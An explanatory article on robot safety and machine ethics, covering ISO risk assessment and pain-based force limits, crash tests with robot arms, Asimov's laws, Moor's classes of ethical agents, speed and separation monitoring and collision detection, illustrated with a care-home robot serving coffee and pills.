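# From physical safety to ethical behaviour in robots

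## What would an ethical robot do that a safe one does not?

Robot safety is the engineering discipline of building and running robots so that they do not injure people. It developed in factories, where fences kept workers away from robot arms that could crush them. Engineers have since added sensors, force limits and control software that let people and robots share a room. Machine ethics is a younger and much smaller field in which researchers try to build machines that choose between actions on ethical grounds. Some of them took their method directly from safety engineering, so their machines predict what an action will do and rule it out if it would harm someone.

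The two fields meet wherever robots work among people who are not trained to work with them. Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use today repeat a single task. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. It also describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and applesauce to residents' rooms and fetch water for their pills. Robots that versatile are still unreliable, but the care home is a good test case because a single errand there raises most of the problems that matter. In one such errand, a robot brings a cup of hot coffee to a resident in her eighties whose hands shake.

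### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers take their basic vocabulary from *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for designers of every kind of machine. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as any circumstance that exposes a person to a hazard. ISO lists high temperature as an example of a hazard, so the coffee is a hazard from the moment the robot pours it. The hazardous situation begins when somebody comes close enough for a spill to reach them.

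Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A lid on the cup makes a spill less likely, and cooler coffee makes any burn milder. ISO's definition leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest method is to multiply them, so that halving the chance of a burn reduces the risk as much as halving its severity. Either number alone can mislead. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A household can tolerate those mistakes if they are badly folded towels, but not if even a few of them spill coffee in someone's lap.

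Risk assessment is the procedure for finding such problems before the machine reaches its users. ISO sets out the steps in a fixed order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that the designer can reasonably foresee (a resident who hauls herself out of her chair by the robot's arm, say).
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which people meet them.
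3. Estimate the risk of each.
4. Evaluate whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard, or reduce its risk with protective measures.

Physical safety in a robot means freedom from unacceptable risk that its motion, force, tools or load will injure somebody. To reduce that risk, the designer first tries to change the machine itself, for instance by having it pour at a lower temperature. The designer then adds guards and sensors to address the risks that the design could not remove, and uses warnings and instructions to inform the user about the rest. Some risk always remains, so a machine is safe in this sense when the designer has reduced its risk adequately.

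This procedure already contains some ethics. ISO tells designers to put the machine's safety first, then its ability to do its job, then its ease of use, and then its cost. A committee settled this ranking of values years before any particular robot worked with a resident, and the robot itself does no ranking.

### The safe state

Machine safety also depends heavily on the safe state, a harmless condition that a machine can enter when something goes wrong. The safe state is usually standstill. Its great advantage is that the machine can enter it without diagnosing the problem. If a sensor fails or a nurse hits the emergency stop while a robot is bringing a resident coffee, the robot stops with the cup in its hand and the resident has to wait.

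Most machines are stopped by cutting the power, but a walking humanoid without power falls over, and the fall is itself a hazard. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens examine this problem in a small work cell where a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid, picks up and puts down one-inch cubes beside a conveyor. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone stepping through it, guards the open side. Because the robot must stop without falling, its safe state has to be a balanced stand, with the motors on and the control software still working. Established methods can rate the light curtain and the controller that issues the stop command, but no certified method yet covers how the robot responds to that command. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

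The gap is wider at some moments than others, since a robot in mid-stride may have no good way to stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes training a neural network to predict whether a backup controller could bring the robot to a stable halt from its present state, so that the robot can stay within states from which it is predicted to stop safely. The engineering is difficult, but nobody disputes the goal, since everyone involved agrees that a robot standing still and upright is no longer dangerous.

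### Coffee, pills and two residents

Most robots run a version of a loop called sense-plan-act. The robot reads its cameras and other sensors, updates its model of the surroundings, picks a movement and carries it out with its motors. The loop then repeats, many times a second on a fast machine. Some designs skip the model and couple sensors directly to movements. A protective rule can act at any point in the loop. As the care robot nears the resident's chair, its sensors register a person ahead, its planner discards every path that runs through her, and its arm slows down. Avoiding a collision with her is a matter of physical safety, and it depends on positions, speeds and forces, which instruments can measure.

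The robot holds out the cup without touching anyone, and its arm stops gently at the right distance. But the coffee is scalding, and her hands shake. Avoiding this sort of harm is called semantic safety, because the danger depends on what things are and mean. The robot needs to know that the coffee is hot, that a tremor makes a spill likely, and that a burn is worse on old skin. Researchers are now testing whether language models can give a robot this knowledge.

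Ordinary risk assessment already considers hot drinks and bad decisions. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. The draft of its successor, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), keeps a clause on autonomous decisions and has others on extreme temperatures and on robots that become unstable while carrying loads. In mid-2026 the new edition was a final draft awaiting ISO's approval. A designer working from either text could cap the temperature of every drink the robot serves. That would protect the woman with the tremor, but everybody else in the building would get lukewarm coffee too. To avoid this, the robot would have to tell her apart from her neighbour as it hands over the cup, because the designer cannot fully do so in advance.

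Suppose the robot brings her pills with a glass of water and she refuses them. It isn't about to hit or burn her, but the definition of harm includes damage to health, and missing a dose may damage hers. A machine built only to minimise harm would therefore keep pressing the pills on her. Most people would say that a competent adult may refuse her medicine. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson count respect for the patient's autonomy among three duties they take from biomedical ethics. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they make this duty conditional on the patient sufficiently understanding her situation. A refusal carries less weight if she is confused or thinks the pills are sweets. The robot would therefore have to judge her state of mind as well as her health before it could tell what respecting her requires.

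Existing machines can get this wrong in small ways. In a demonstration video, a simple reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the medication is. Nobody gets hurt, but this is an insulting way to treat a competent adult.

Suppose, finally, that the woman has spilled the coffee on her wrist and is calling for cold water, while across the corridor a man has slid halfway out of his chair and is also calling for help. The robot can reach only one of them in time. Going to either person would be physically safe, and so would staying in its safe state while both wait. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a milder case in which two residents want the television remote for different programmes. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before and explains to the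 other that this is fair.

A safety engineer might reply that these cases only call for risk assessment with a longer list of hazards. That would solve most of the coffee problem, if the list were good enough and the robot could recognise what was on it. It is less convincing for the pills, because her refusal matters even when accepting it makes harm more likely. It also does not settle the case of the two residents. The estimated risks could be equal, or the robot could keep the total risk low by always helping whoever is nearest, and the man at the far end of the corridor would still have reason to complain.

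### Ethics for people and ethics for robots

Two fields deal with such cases. Alan Winfield (2025), a roboticist, describes robot ethics as ethics for humans and machine ethics as ethics for robots in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. Robot ethics covers questions that the people who design, sell and use the robot have to answer, such as whether a care home should replace its night staff with a machine and what the manufacturer may record in a bedroom. Whether the robot should offer the pills again in an hour is a question of machine ethics if the robot is to work out the answer for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* draws a similar distinction between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) aim for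 machines that behave towards their users in an ethically acceptable way, and they argue that such machines must represent ethical principles explicitly.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor uses "robot ethics" to mean what Winfield and the Andersons call "machine ethics". The article is best known for its classification of ethical agents, which researchers still use to describe how much ethics a machine contains.

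An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A more serious one is the robot jockey that replaces exploited children in Qatar's camel races. The care robot is also an ethical impact agent once it is in use.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor cites the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. The cash machine acts as an honest clerk would, but it has no representation of honesty. Winfield adds the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal. A care robot that cannot pour coffee above a set temperature is also an implicit ethical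 agent, as is every robot that meets the safety standards.

An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about its situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, whereas an implicit agent only acts according to ethics. The Andersons' robot is a real but narrow example, which uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication. Moor thought research should target explicit agents, because aiming for full moral agency was too ambitious and settling for built-in safety features was "to be content with too little". Winfield wrote in July 2025 that researchers had demonstrated very few explicit ethical agents because they are so hard to build, and that no ethical robots were in real-world use.

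A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The only known examples are human adults of sound mind. Some philosophers would reserve the word "ethical" for full ethical agents.

Moor allows that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The coffee robot is implicit if it has one temperature limit. If designers then add a limit for each resident, a rule for residents who ask for an exception, and a way to weigh the request against the tremor, the robot becomes explicit at some point, though no single step makes it so. Moor adds that competence would not settle whether a robot should decide for someone. A robot might choose a person's next meal very well, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

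### The two halves of Asimov's First Law

The best-known rules for robot behaviour are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law is that "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

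The First Law contains two rules. "May not injure" is a safety rule, and a robot can satisfy it by standing still. Asimov later wrote that versions of his laws are implicit in almost every tool. For a tool, the First Law becomes the requirement that it must not be unsafe to use, which is why hammers have handles. Tools have no duty to rescue anyone, but the First Law's clause about inaction gives robots that duty and, as Winfield observes, allows them to be morally proactive. It also means that a robot can't always satisfy the law by stopping. If the resident is about to slip on the coffee she has spilled, a robot that does nothing follows the first rule but breaks the second. To follow both, it may have to move quickly towards a frail person and take hold of her, which its safety functions exist to prevent.

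Asimov said that he added the clause because of a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, which follows the commandment not to kill by saying that one "needst not strive officiously to keep alive". He tried removing the clause in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", in which robots keep being destroyed as they rush to save scientists from radiation that is harmless to humans for short periods. The station therefore orders robots whose First Law forbids only injury. Susan Calvin, the story's robot psychologist, points out that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. Letting go would not in itself injure him, and the shortened law does not require the catch, so the care robot could do the same with a cup.

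Keeping the clause causes problems too. Moor notes that robots bound by it might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, or interfere with their owners' plans because most plans carry some risk. When the woman in the care home refuses her pills, she is giving an order, but the Second Law yields to the First, so a robot that expected her health to suffer would have to overrule her. For the same reason, it might well stop bringing her coffee.

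## How hard may a robot touch a person?

A motor controller cannot follow the rule "may not injure" until somebody turns it into a limit on force or speed. ISO made an early attempt in a 2006 standard for industrial robots, which required a robot working near people to keep its tool to 0.25 m/s, its power to 80 W or its static force to 150 newtons (N), about the weight of a 15 kg suitcase. The speed limit is very low, about the speed at which a cup lands after falling three millimetres. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) could find no basis for these figures in what a human body can withstand, so they borrowed the car industry's methods and began testing robot collisions on crash-test dummies.

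### Crash tests with a robot arm

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes crash tests of DLR's Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm designed for work beside people. At the German automobile club's crash-test centre, the arm struck a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at speeds from 0.2 m/s to 2 m/s, close to the arm's top speed. DLR titled a film of the tests "Approaching Asimov's 1st Law".

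Researchers judged blows to the head by the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a score from car testing. An engineer averages the head's acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over a short stretch of the impact, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the stretch in seconds. The HIC is the highest value for any stretch of up to 36 milliseconds. Because of the exponent, a brief, violent jolt counts for far more than a long, gentle push. The exponent also magnifies errors in the acceleration. Two pioneering robotics studies from 2004 entered it in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity, which made their scores about 300 times too high.

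With the right units, the arm looked harmless. Its scores for head, neck and chest all fell in the lowest quarter of the green band used by EuroNCAP, the European car-safety programme. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, five times the arm's speed. The arm then struck a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and at up to 1.5 m/s on the head, without causing injury. Haddadin and colleagues called this the "ultimate proof" of low risk, but that is a strong claim to base on one person.

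Haddadin and colleagues also tested three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, against a simplified dummy head. The two heavier robots had almost the same scores, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, extra mass hardly changes the blow, and only speed matters. Being hit by an enormous robot at 2 m/s is much like walking into a wall at that speed. They calculated that a robot with an effective mass of 17 kg at the point of contact produces 90% of the maximum force possible for any robot at the same speed.

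However, the HIC is a poor measure of the harm robots do to people. It is meant to distinguish life-threatening head injuries from survivable ones, and it barely reflects injuries such as a broken jaw. The forces in the tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 m/s.

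The lightweight arm could sense a collision through its joints, but reacting to it did not soften a rigid blow to the head. Such a blow is over in 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the joints has had time to rise. Haddadin and colleagues then triggered the reaction from an accelerometer at the point of impact, to approximate perfect detection, and tried several ways of responding. The injury scores were the same as with no response, because the motors could not take energy out of the moving arm fast enough. In simulations, springier joints did not help either. The team concluded that a soft covering would help.

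All these results assume the head is free to move away. If it is against a wall, the robot's mass matters a great deal, because the person's body has to absorb the energy until the robot stops. In simulations at 2 m/s, the lightweight arm pressed a trapped upper jaw with 1,200 N and the 2,350 kg robot pressed it with 23,600 N. Either force would break the bone. At 1 m/s, the lightweight arm would not have broken the bone.

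Even a slow, light arm can crush someone when it is almost straight, because the force it can exert as it passes through full extension is in theory unlimited. The force builds up gradually in this case, so collision detection does help. In one calculation, it cut the range of positions in which the arm could break the jaw from 27 cm to about 2 cm. Clamping accounted for most robot injuries in records from an American car workers' union.

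### From injury to pain

ISO eventually chose the onset of pain as its threshold, which is stricter than injury. ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, covers four ways of working. One of them, power and force limiting, allows contact between robot and person as long as force and pressure stay below limits set at that threshold.

Pain is a convenient threshold because it normally comes before injury and researchers can measure it in volunteers. Data on slight injuries are much harder to get. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note that existing estimates come mainly from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor guides to when a living person starts to bruise.

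The pain data came largely from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. They used an algometer, a device that pushed a small aluminium block with rounded edges against the skin. These experiments gave ISO its pressure limits for slow clamping. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that the limits for blunt contact and for impacts had a weaker basis. They were estimates from a literature survey, which ISO regards as preliminary.

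ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body and keeps pressing. In transient contact, the person can recoil and the force lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so ISO doubles the limits for transient contact everywhere except the face and skull. For a hand or a chest, the limit is 140 N in quasi-static contact and 280 N in transient contact.

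### From a force to a speed

A robot can control its speed before a collision, but it cannot directly set the force of the impact. A simple model with two masses and a spring relates the speed to the force. The masses represent the robot and the part of the body it hits, and the spring represents the flesh that compresses between them.

The robot arrives at speed *v*, the flesh compresses, and the body part starts to move. At the moment of greatest compression the two masses are moving together at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that speed, and with it the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring:

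E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring of stiffness *k* that is pushing back with force *F* holds this much energy:

E = F²/2k

Setting the two expressions equal and taking *F* as the pain limit gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F/√(μk)

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that this limit is too cautious because ISO assumed a fully inelastic collision, one without any rebound. Zanella and colleagues derive the same limit without that assumption. The force on the flesh peaks when the two masses are moving at the same velocity. Any rebound comes afterwards and cannot affect the peak, so the formula seems sound on this point.

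As a rule of thumb, the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts (M) plus the payload: m_robot = M/2 + payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg tray has an effective mass of 12 kg.

Suppose this arm hits someone's hand. ISO gives a hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The reduced mass is then 0.57 kg, and a limit of 280 N allows a speed of 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s. A chest is softer, at 25 N/mm, but it has an effective mass of 40 kg, which raises the reduced mass to 9.2 kg and lowers the allowed speed to about 0.58 m/s.

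The table extends the calculation to other parts of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO stiffnesses, masses and force limits for pressing used here. The last column assumes the body part cannot move and applies the limit for pressing.

| Body region | Limit for pressing (N) | Limit for a knock (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed if free (m/s) | Top speed if trapped (m/s) |
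|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The lower leg has the mass of a whole person because someone who is standing cannot easily pull a leg out of the way.

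### A hand on the table

A free hand has the highest permissible speed in the table because it is so light that the robot knocks it aside. Doubling the robot's mass to 24 kg lowers the hand's limit by only about 1%, compared with about a fifth for the chest.

If the same 12 kg arm comes down at 1.35 m/s on a hand resting on a table, the model predicts a force of about 1,280 N, more than four times the limit for a knock. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's formula has no separate case for a trapped body part. They recommend treating the trapped part's mass as infinite, as in the last column of the table, which cuts the allowed speed for a hand by almost 90%.

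ISO's definitions make this mistake easy. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification first defines transient contact by whether the person can recoil and later adds that the contact is short. Many robots now back off as soon as they sense a collision, so contact can be short even when a hand is against a table and cannot recoil. An engineer who goes by duration alone will then use the formula for a free hand. For four commercial robots, that formula gave speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. The team expected forces above 500 N at those speeds, more than its measuring device could take, and did not run the tests.

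Kirschner and colleagues also tested treating the hand as immovable while keeping the 280 N limit. The robots then moved at only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, but near the centre of their workspaces all four still exceeded the limit, hitting the device with 289 to 427 N. The researchers advise against relying on the model at all for trapped contact. The alternative is to measure the forces, and they estimate that checking three contact points against two body parts takes more than five hours. A factory would have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed the robot's workspace.

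Part of the error comes from the half-mass rule. A robot's effective mass depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow, because an arm gives way more easily in some directions than in others. For one Franka Emika arm, the rule gives 5.5 kg, while a calculation from the arm's full dynamics gave 2.9 kg in the test position. An overestimate like this only slows the robot down, but in other postures the rule can underestimate the mass, which makes the permissible speed too high.

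Even the fuller calculation can be badly wrong. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) estimated the effective mass of a robot arm from the impacts they measured. At low speeds, one arm hit as if it had a mass of 60 kg, while the value calculated from its dynamics was 12.5 kg. They suspect that the controller's reaction to a collision contributes to the force.

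A robot that can't distinguish a hand from a face must treat every possible contact as a blow to the face. For the Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues put the resulting speed limit at 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the head could be trapped. At 0.10 m/s, moving a cup of coffee one metre takes ten seconds. Most industrial installations lack the sensing to rule out these worst cases reliably, so they either run slowly or depend on someone having ruled them out in advance.

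### Soft skins and small edges

Padding can recover some of that speed. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions involving two collaborative arms and one ordinary industrial robot, with and without AIRSKIN, a commercial covering of air-filled pads that also detect contact. Two of the researchers worked for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes AIRSKIN, but the team published the full data.

When the target was free to move, the padding reduced the peak force by 40 to 46%. Switching on the pads' sensors did not change the peak further, which agrees with DLR's finding that detection comes too late to soften a rigid impact. The industrial robot weighs about 255 kg, yet its impact force stayed below 280 N at up to 0.6 m/s even without padding, as expected if mass stops mattering beyond a certain point. When the target could not move, the same robot exceeded 500 N in one direction at speeds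 above 0.3 m/s, even though its skin triggered a stop.

Svarny and colleagues propose adding the energy that the padding absorbs to ISO's formula. If the pad can compress by a distance *d* and has stiffness *k_s*, the energy balance becomes

½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s·d²

This raises the permissible speed of one arm from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s for a trapped hand and a 280 N limit. In some of the measurements, a robot could move at four times the speed ISO's formula allows and still stay within the force limit.

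Edges concentrate force on a small area, so ISO limits pressure as well as force and excludes sharp contact altogether. Behrens and colleagues count contact as sharp if its area is less than half a square centimetre. A smooth, rounded arm may meet the limits easily when it is empty but fail to meet them when it is holding a fork.

The force a person can take without pain may not rise in proportion to contact area. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square blocks against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with a block 7 mm wide, 64 N with one 14 mm wide and only 32 N with one 24 mm wide. The same pattern appeared at all six places they tested. They think the larger blocks load deeper tissue, but they have not established the mechanism. Their results cast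 doubt on the earlier work of Zanella and colleagues, who assume that only pressure matters when they write that permissible speed rises in proportion to area. The 14 mm block, which gave the highest values, is the size that the Mainz researchers and most later studies used.

### Whose pain?

ISO sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds that the Mainz researchers recorded, so about three quarters of the people tested would already have felt some pain at the limit. The limits are therefore less protective than the phrase "onset of pain" suggests.

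Some of the data may also be wrong. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people and an identical block. At the 90th percentile, pain in the abdomen began at 49 N/cm² in the control group, compared with 335 in the Mainz data. Across the body, the Mainz values were on average nearly three times as high as the control group's. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a Korean study of 90 men, reported values much closer to the control group's.

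In their main experiment, Behrens and colleagues tested about a hundred people, using an algometer for slow pressure and a pendulum for blows. On average, people tolerated about 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in slow pressing, which is reasonably close to ISO's doubling rule, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body. Their results for the back of the hand were close to ISO's limits. For a blow to the breastbone, they propose 110 N, well under half of ISO's 280 N. That limit would lower the permissible speed for the 12 kg arm near a chest from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s.

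A limit that permits pain may still prevent injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the force at which pain begins, and none of their own subjects was harmed. They suggest that future standards might include a limit based on injury, since limits based on pain make robots slow. Such a limit would be reasonable for a healthy factory worker who gets something in return for the extra risk, such as better pay.

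Differences between people make any single limit hard to defend. Behrens and colleagues used a statistical model of their data to estimate the typical threshold for slow, blunt pressure on the breastbone at about 37 N for women and 70 N for men. ISO's limit there is 140 N for both. They assumed a workforce that was 70% male when proposing their own limits, so a workplace with a larger share of women would need lower limits.

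ISO wrote the limits for factories, and the choice of subjects reflects this. Behrens and colleagues accepted only healthy people of working age, which in Germany meant 16 to 67. They did not test the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries, and their doctors ruled out the side of the neck as too dangerous for anyone. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports on 40 subjects, all men. Lucas and colleagues tested only men because their funder asked them to, and they note that older people tend to have lower pain thresholds.

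The care-home resident in her eighties therefore falls outside all of these experiments. Haddadin and colleagues also warn against applying the bone-strength figures in their injury analysis to children or the elderly. The limits don't cover much of what a care robot would do for her, either. A robot that helps her out of a chair has to hold and pull her for several seconds, and may do so many times a day. Zanella and colleagues found that current standards do not address the strain that such prolonged or repeated contact can cause. ISO nevertheless carried the 2016 limits unchanged into its 2025 standard for industrial robot systems.

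## How does a robot avoid a collision or soften one?

Speed and separation monitoring, another of the four ways of working in ISO/TS 15066, stops the robot before anyone can reach it, so the robot does not need a force limit. In the simplest version, a light curtain surrounds the robot and stops it when somebody steps through. A more flexible version uses cameras or laser scanners to measure the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the robot when that distance becomes too short.

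### The protective distance

ISO adds up the shortest acceptable distance from six parts. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, before it starts braking.
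- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 m/s, which is a brisk walk.

Suppose an arm is moving towards someone at 1 m/s. Its sensors and controller take 0.1 s to react, and its brakes need another 0.3 s to stop it. The person can keep walking for the whole 0.4 s and covers 0.64 m. The arm travels 0.10 m before it starts braking and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 m while braking. Allowing 0.10 m for the reach into the sensor's field, 0.05 m for uncertainty about the person and 0.01 m for uncertainty about the robot gives

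S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.05 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement. Halving the arm's speed cuts the total to 0.65 m, mainly because the arm stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. At the original speed, each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

Delays can be long when a neural network has to find the person in a camera image. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured these delays by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. Delays were longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A designer has to use this worst case in the formula, since a distance based on the average delay would be too short about half the time. Bricher and Müller also assume a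 higher speed of 2.0 m/s for anyone within half a metre of the robot.

Most sensors used for this purpose cannot tell a person from a delivery cart, so the robot stops for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting carts come closer than people, since hitting a cart costs only money. A pressure-sensitive floor would not reliably distinguish the two by weight, because a loaded worker's foot and a light cart's wheel can press down equally hard. Thermal cameras worked better and detected people up to 4 m away, although clothing hides some body heat. Under this proposal, however, a robot that mistook a person for a cart would let the person come too close.

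Speed and separation monitoring suits a factory better than a care home. Even moving very slowly, the arm in the example would have to stop about a third of a metre from the resident, who would then have to reach for the hot coffee with shaking hands.

### Detecting a collision through the joints

*Robot Collisions*, a survey by Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, argues that it is basically impossible to guarantee that a robot will never hit anyone, because people can move about ten times as fast as a typical geared robot. A robot that works close to people therefore also needs to detect contact. Engineers could cover it in touch-sensitive skin, but the survey favours a method that needs only the sensors inside the robot. KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB have used this method in commercial arms.

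The method is called a momentum observer. The momentum of a single joint is its moment of inertia multiplied by its speed of rotation. For a whole arm the formula is

p = M(q)q̇

where *q* lists the joint angles, *q̇* lists their speeds and *M(q)* is the inertia matrix. The matrix depends on posture, since an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.

The arm's momentum changes only when a torque acts on it. The controller records the torques it commands from the motors, and a mathematical model of the arm gives the effects of gravity and of the joints on one another. Adding these up over time gives the momentum the arm should have. If its actual momentum differs, something outside the model is pushing on the arm.

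De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, a set of lecture slides, turns this difference into a signal called the residual:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫(τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds ]

Here *τ* is the motor torque, *g* is the torque due to gravity, *Cᵀq̇* accounts for the joints' effects on one another, and *K* is a gain that the engineer chooses. The integral runs from the start of the motion to the present. Because the residual also appears inside the integral, it corrects itself continuously. Differentiating the formula shows how it behaves:

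dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

The residual therefore follows the outside torque *τ_ext* with a short lag. After a sudden push, it closes 63% of the gap between them in 1/K seconds. The calculation does not need the joints' accelerations, which are noisy when a computer derives them from position measurements.

Suppose a joint with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² is turning horizontally at 1 radian per second. With the motor off and no friction, its momentum should stay constant. Someone's arm then blocks it with an opposing torque of 20 newton-metres (N·m). If *K* is 50 per second, the value in De Luca's laboratory experiments, the residual passes 5 N·m after about 6 milliseconds and reaches 12.6 N·m after 20 milliseconds. With an alarm threshold of 5 N·m, the robot detects the collision when the joint has lost only about 12% of its momentum.

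A larger gain would shorten the lag but let through more sensor noise. Similarly, a low threshold catches gentle contacts but also causes false alarms. DLR first set the threshold at 10% of each joint's maximum torque and later lowered it to 3–5%. Much of the difficulty comes from errors in the model. If the care robot picks up a 2 kg tray that its model does not include and holds it 0.7 m from its shoulder, gravity adds nearly 14 N·m at that joint, and the observer in the example would report a collision.

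The residual has one component for each joint, which helps to locate the contact. A push on the forearm twists the joints between the forearm and the base, but not the wrist. The outermost joint with a clear residual therefore usually shows which part of the arm was hit.

De Luca and a colleague originally developed the method to detect broken motors. The observer alone can't tell a motor that has lost power from a person leaning on the arm, but this hardly matters unless the robot has ways of reacting other than stopping.

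### Stop, go limp or retreat

*Collision Detection and Reaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, compares several reactions tested at DLR on the Lightweight Robot III, the arm from the crash tests. The arm could stop where it was, go limp or retreat from the push. When it is limp, its motors only hold up its own weight, so it gives way when somebody pushes it. The team also tried using the motors to make the limp arm behave as if it were lighter, but this made little difference.

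To compare the reactions fairly, the team drove the robot at 0.4 m/s into a sled on a spring, a rough imitation of a human arm. None of the reactions reduced the first peak in force, which was over in less than 25 milliseconds. A robot that stopped or retreated moved only 10 to 12 mm further and quickly lost contact, but the sled then bounced back into it. A robot that went limp stayed in contact longer, while the force faded within 400 milliseconds. The researchers recommend retreating first and then going limp.

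They also ran the robot into a person, who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. When it hit the person's chest at 0.7 m/s, the robot detected the collision after about 14 milliseconds. Stopping or going limp kept the force below about 75 N and brought it to zero within a tenth of a second. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded the 150 N limit in ISO's 2006 standard. When the robot hit an outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s, it again reacted too late to reduce the first peak in force, but the reaction removed the push that followed.

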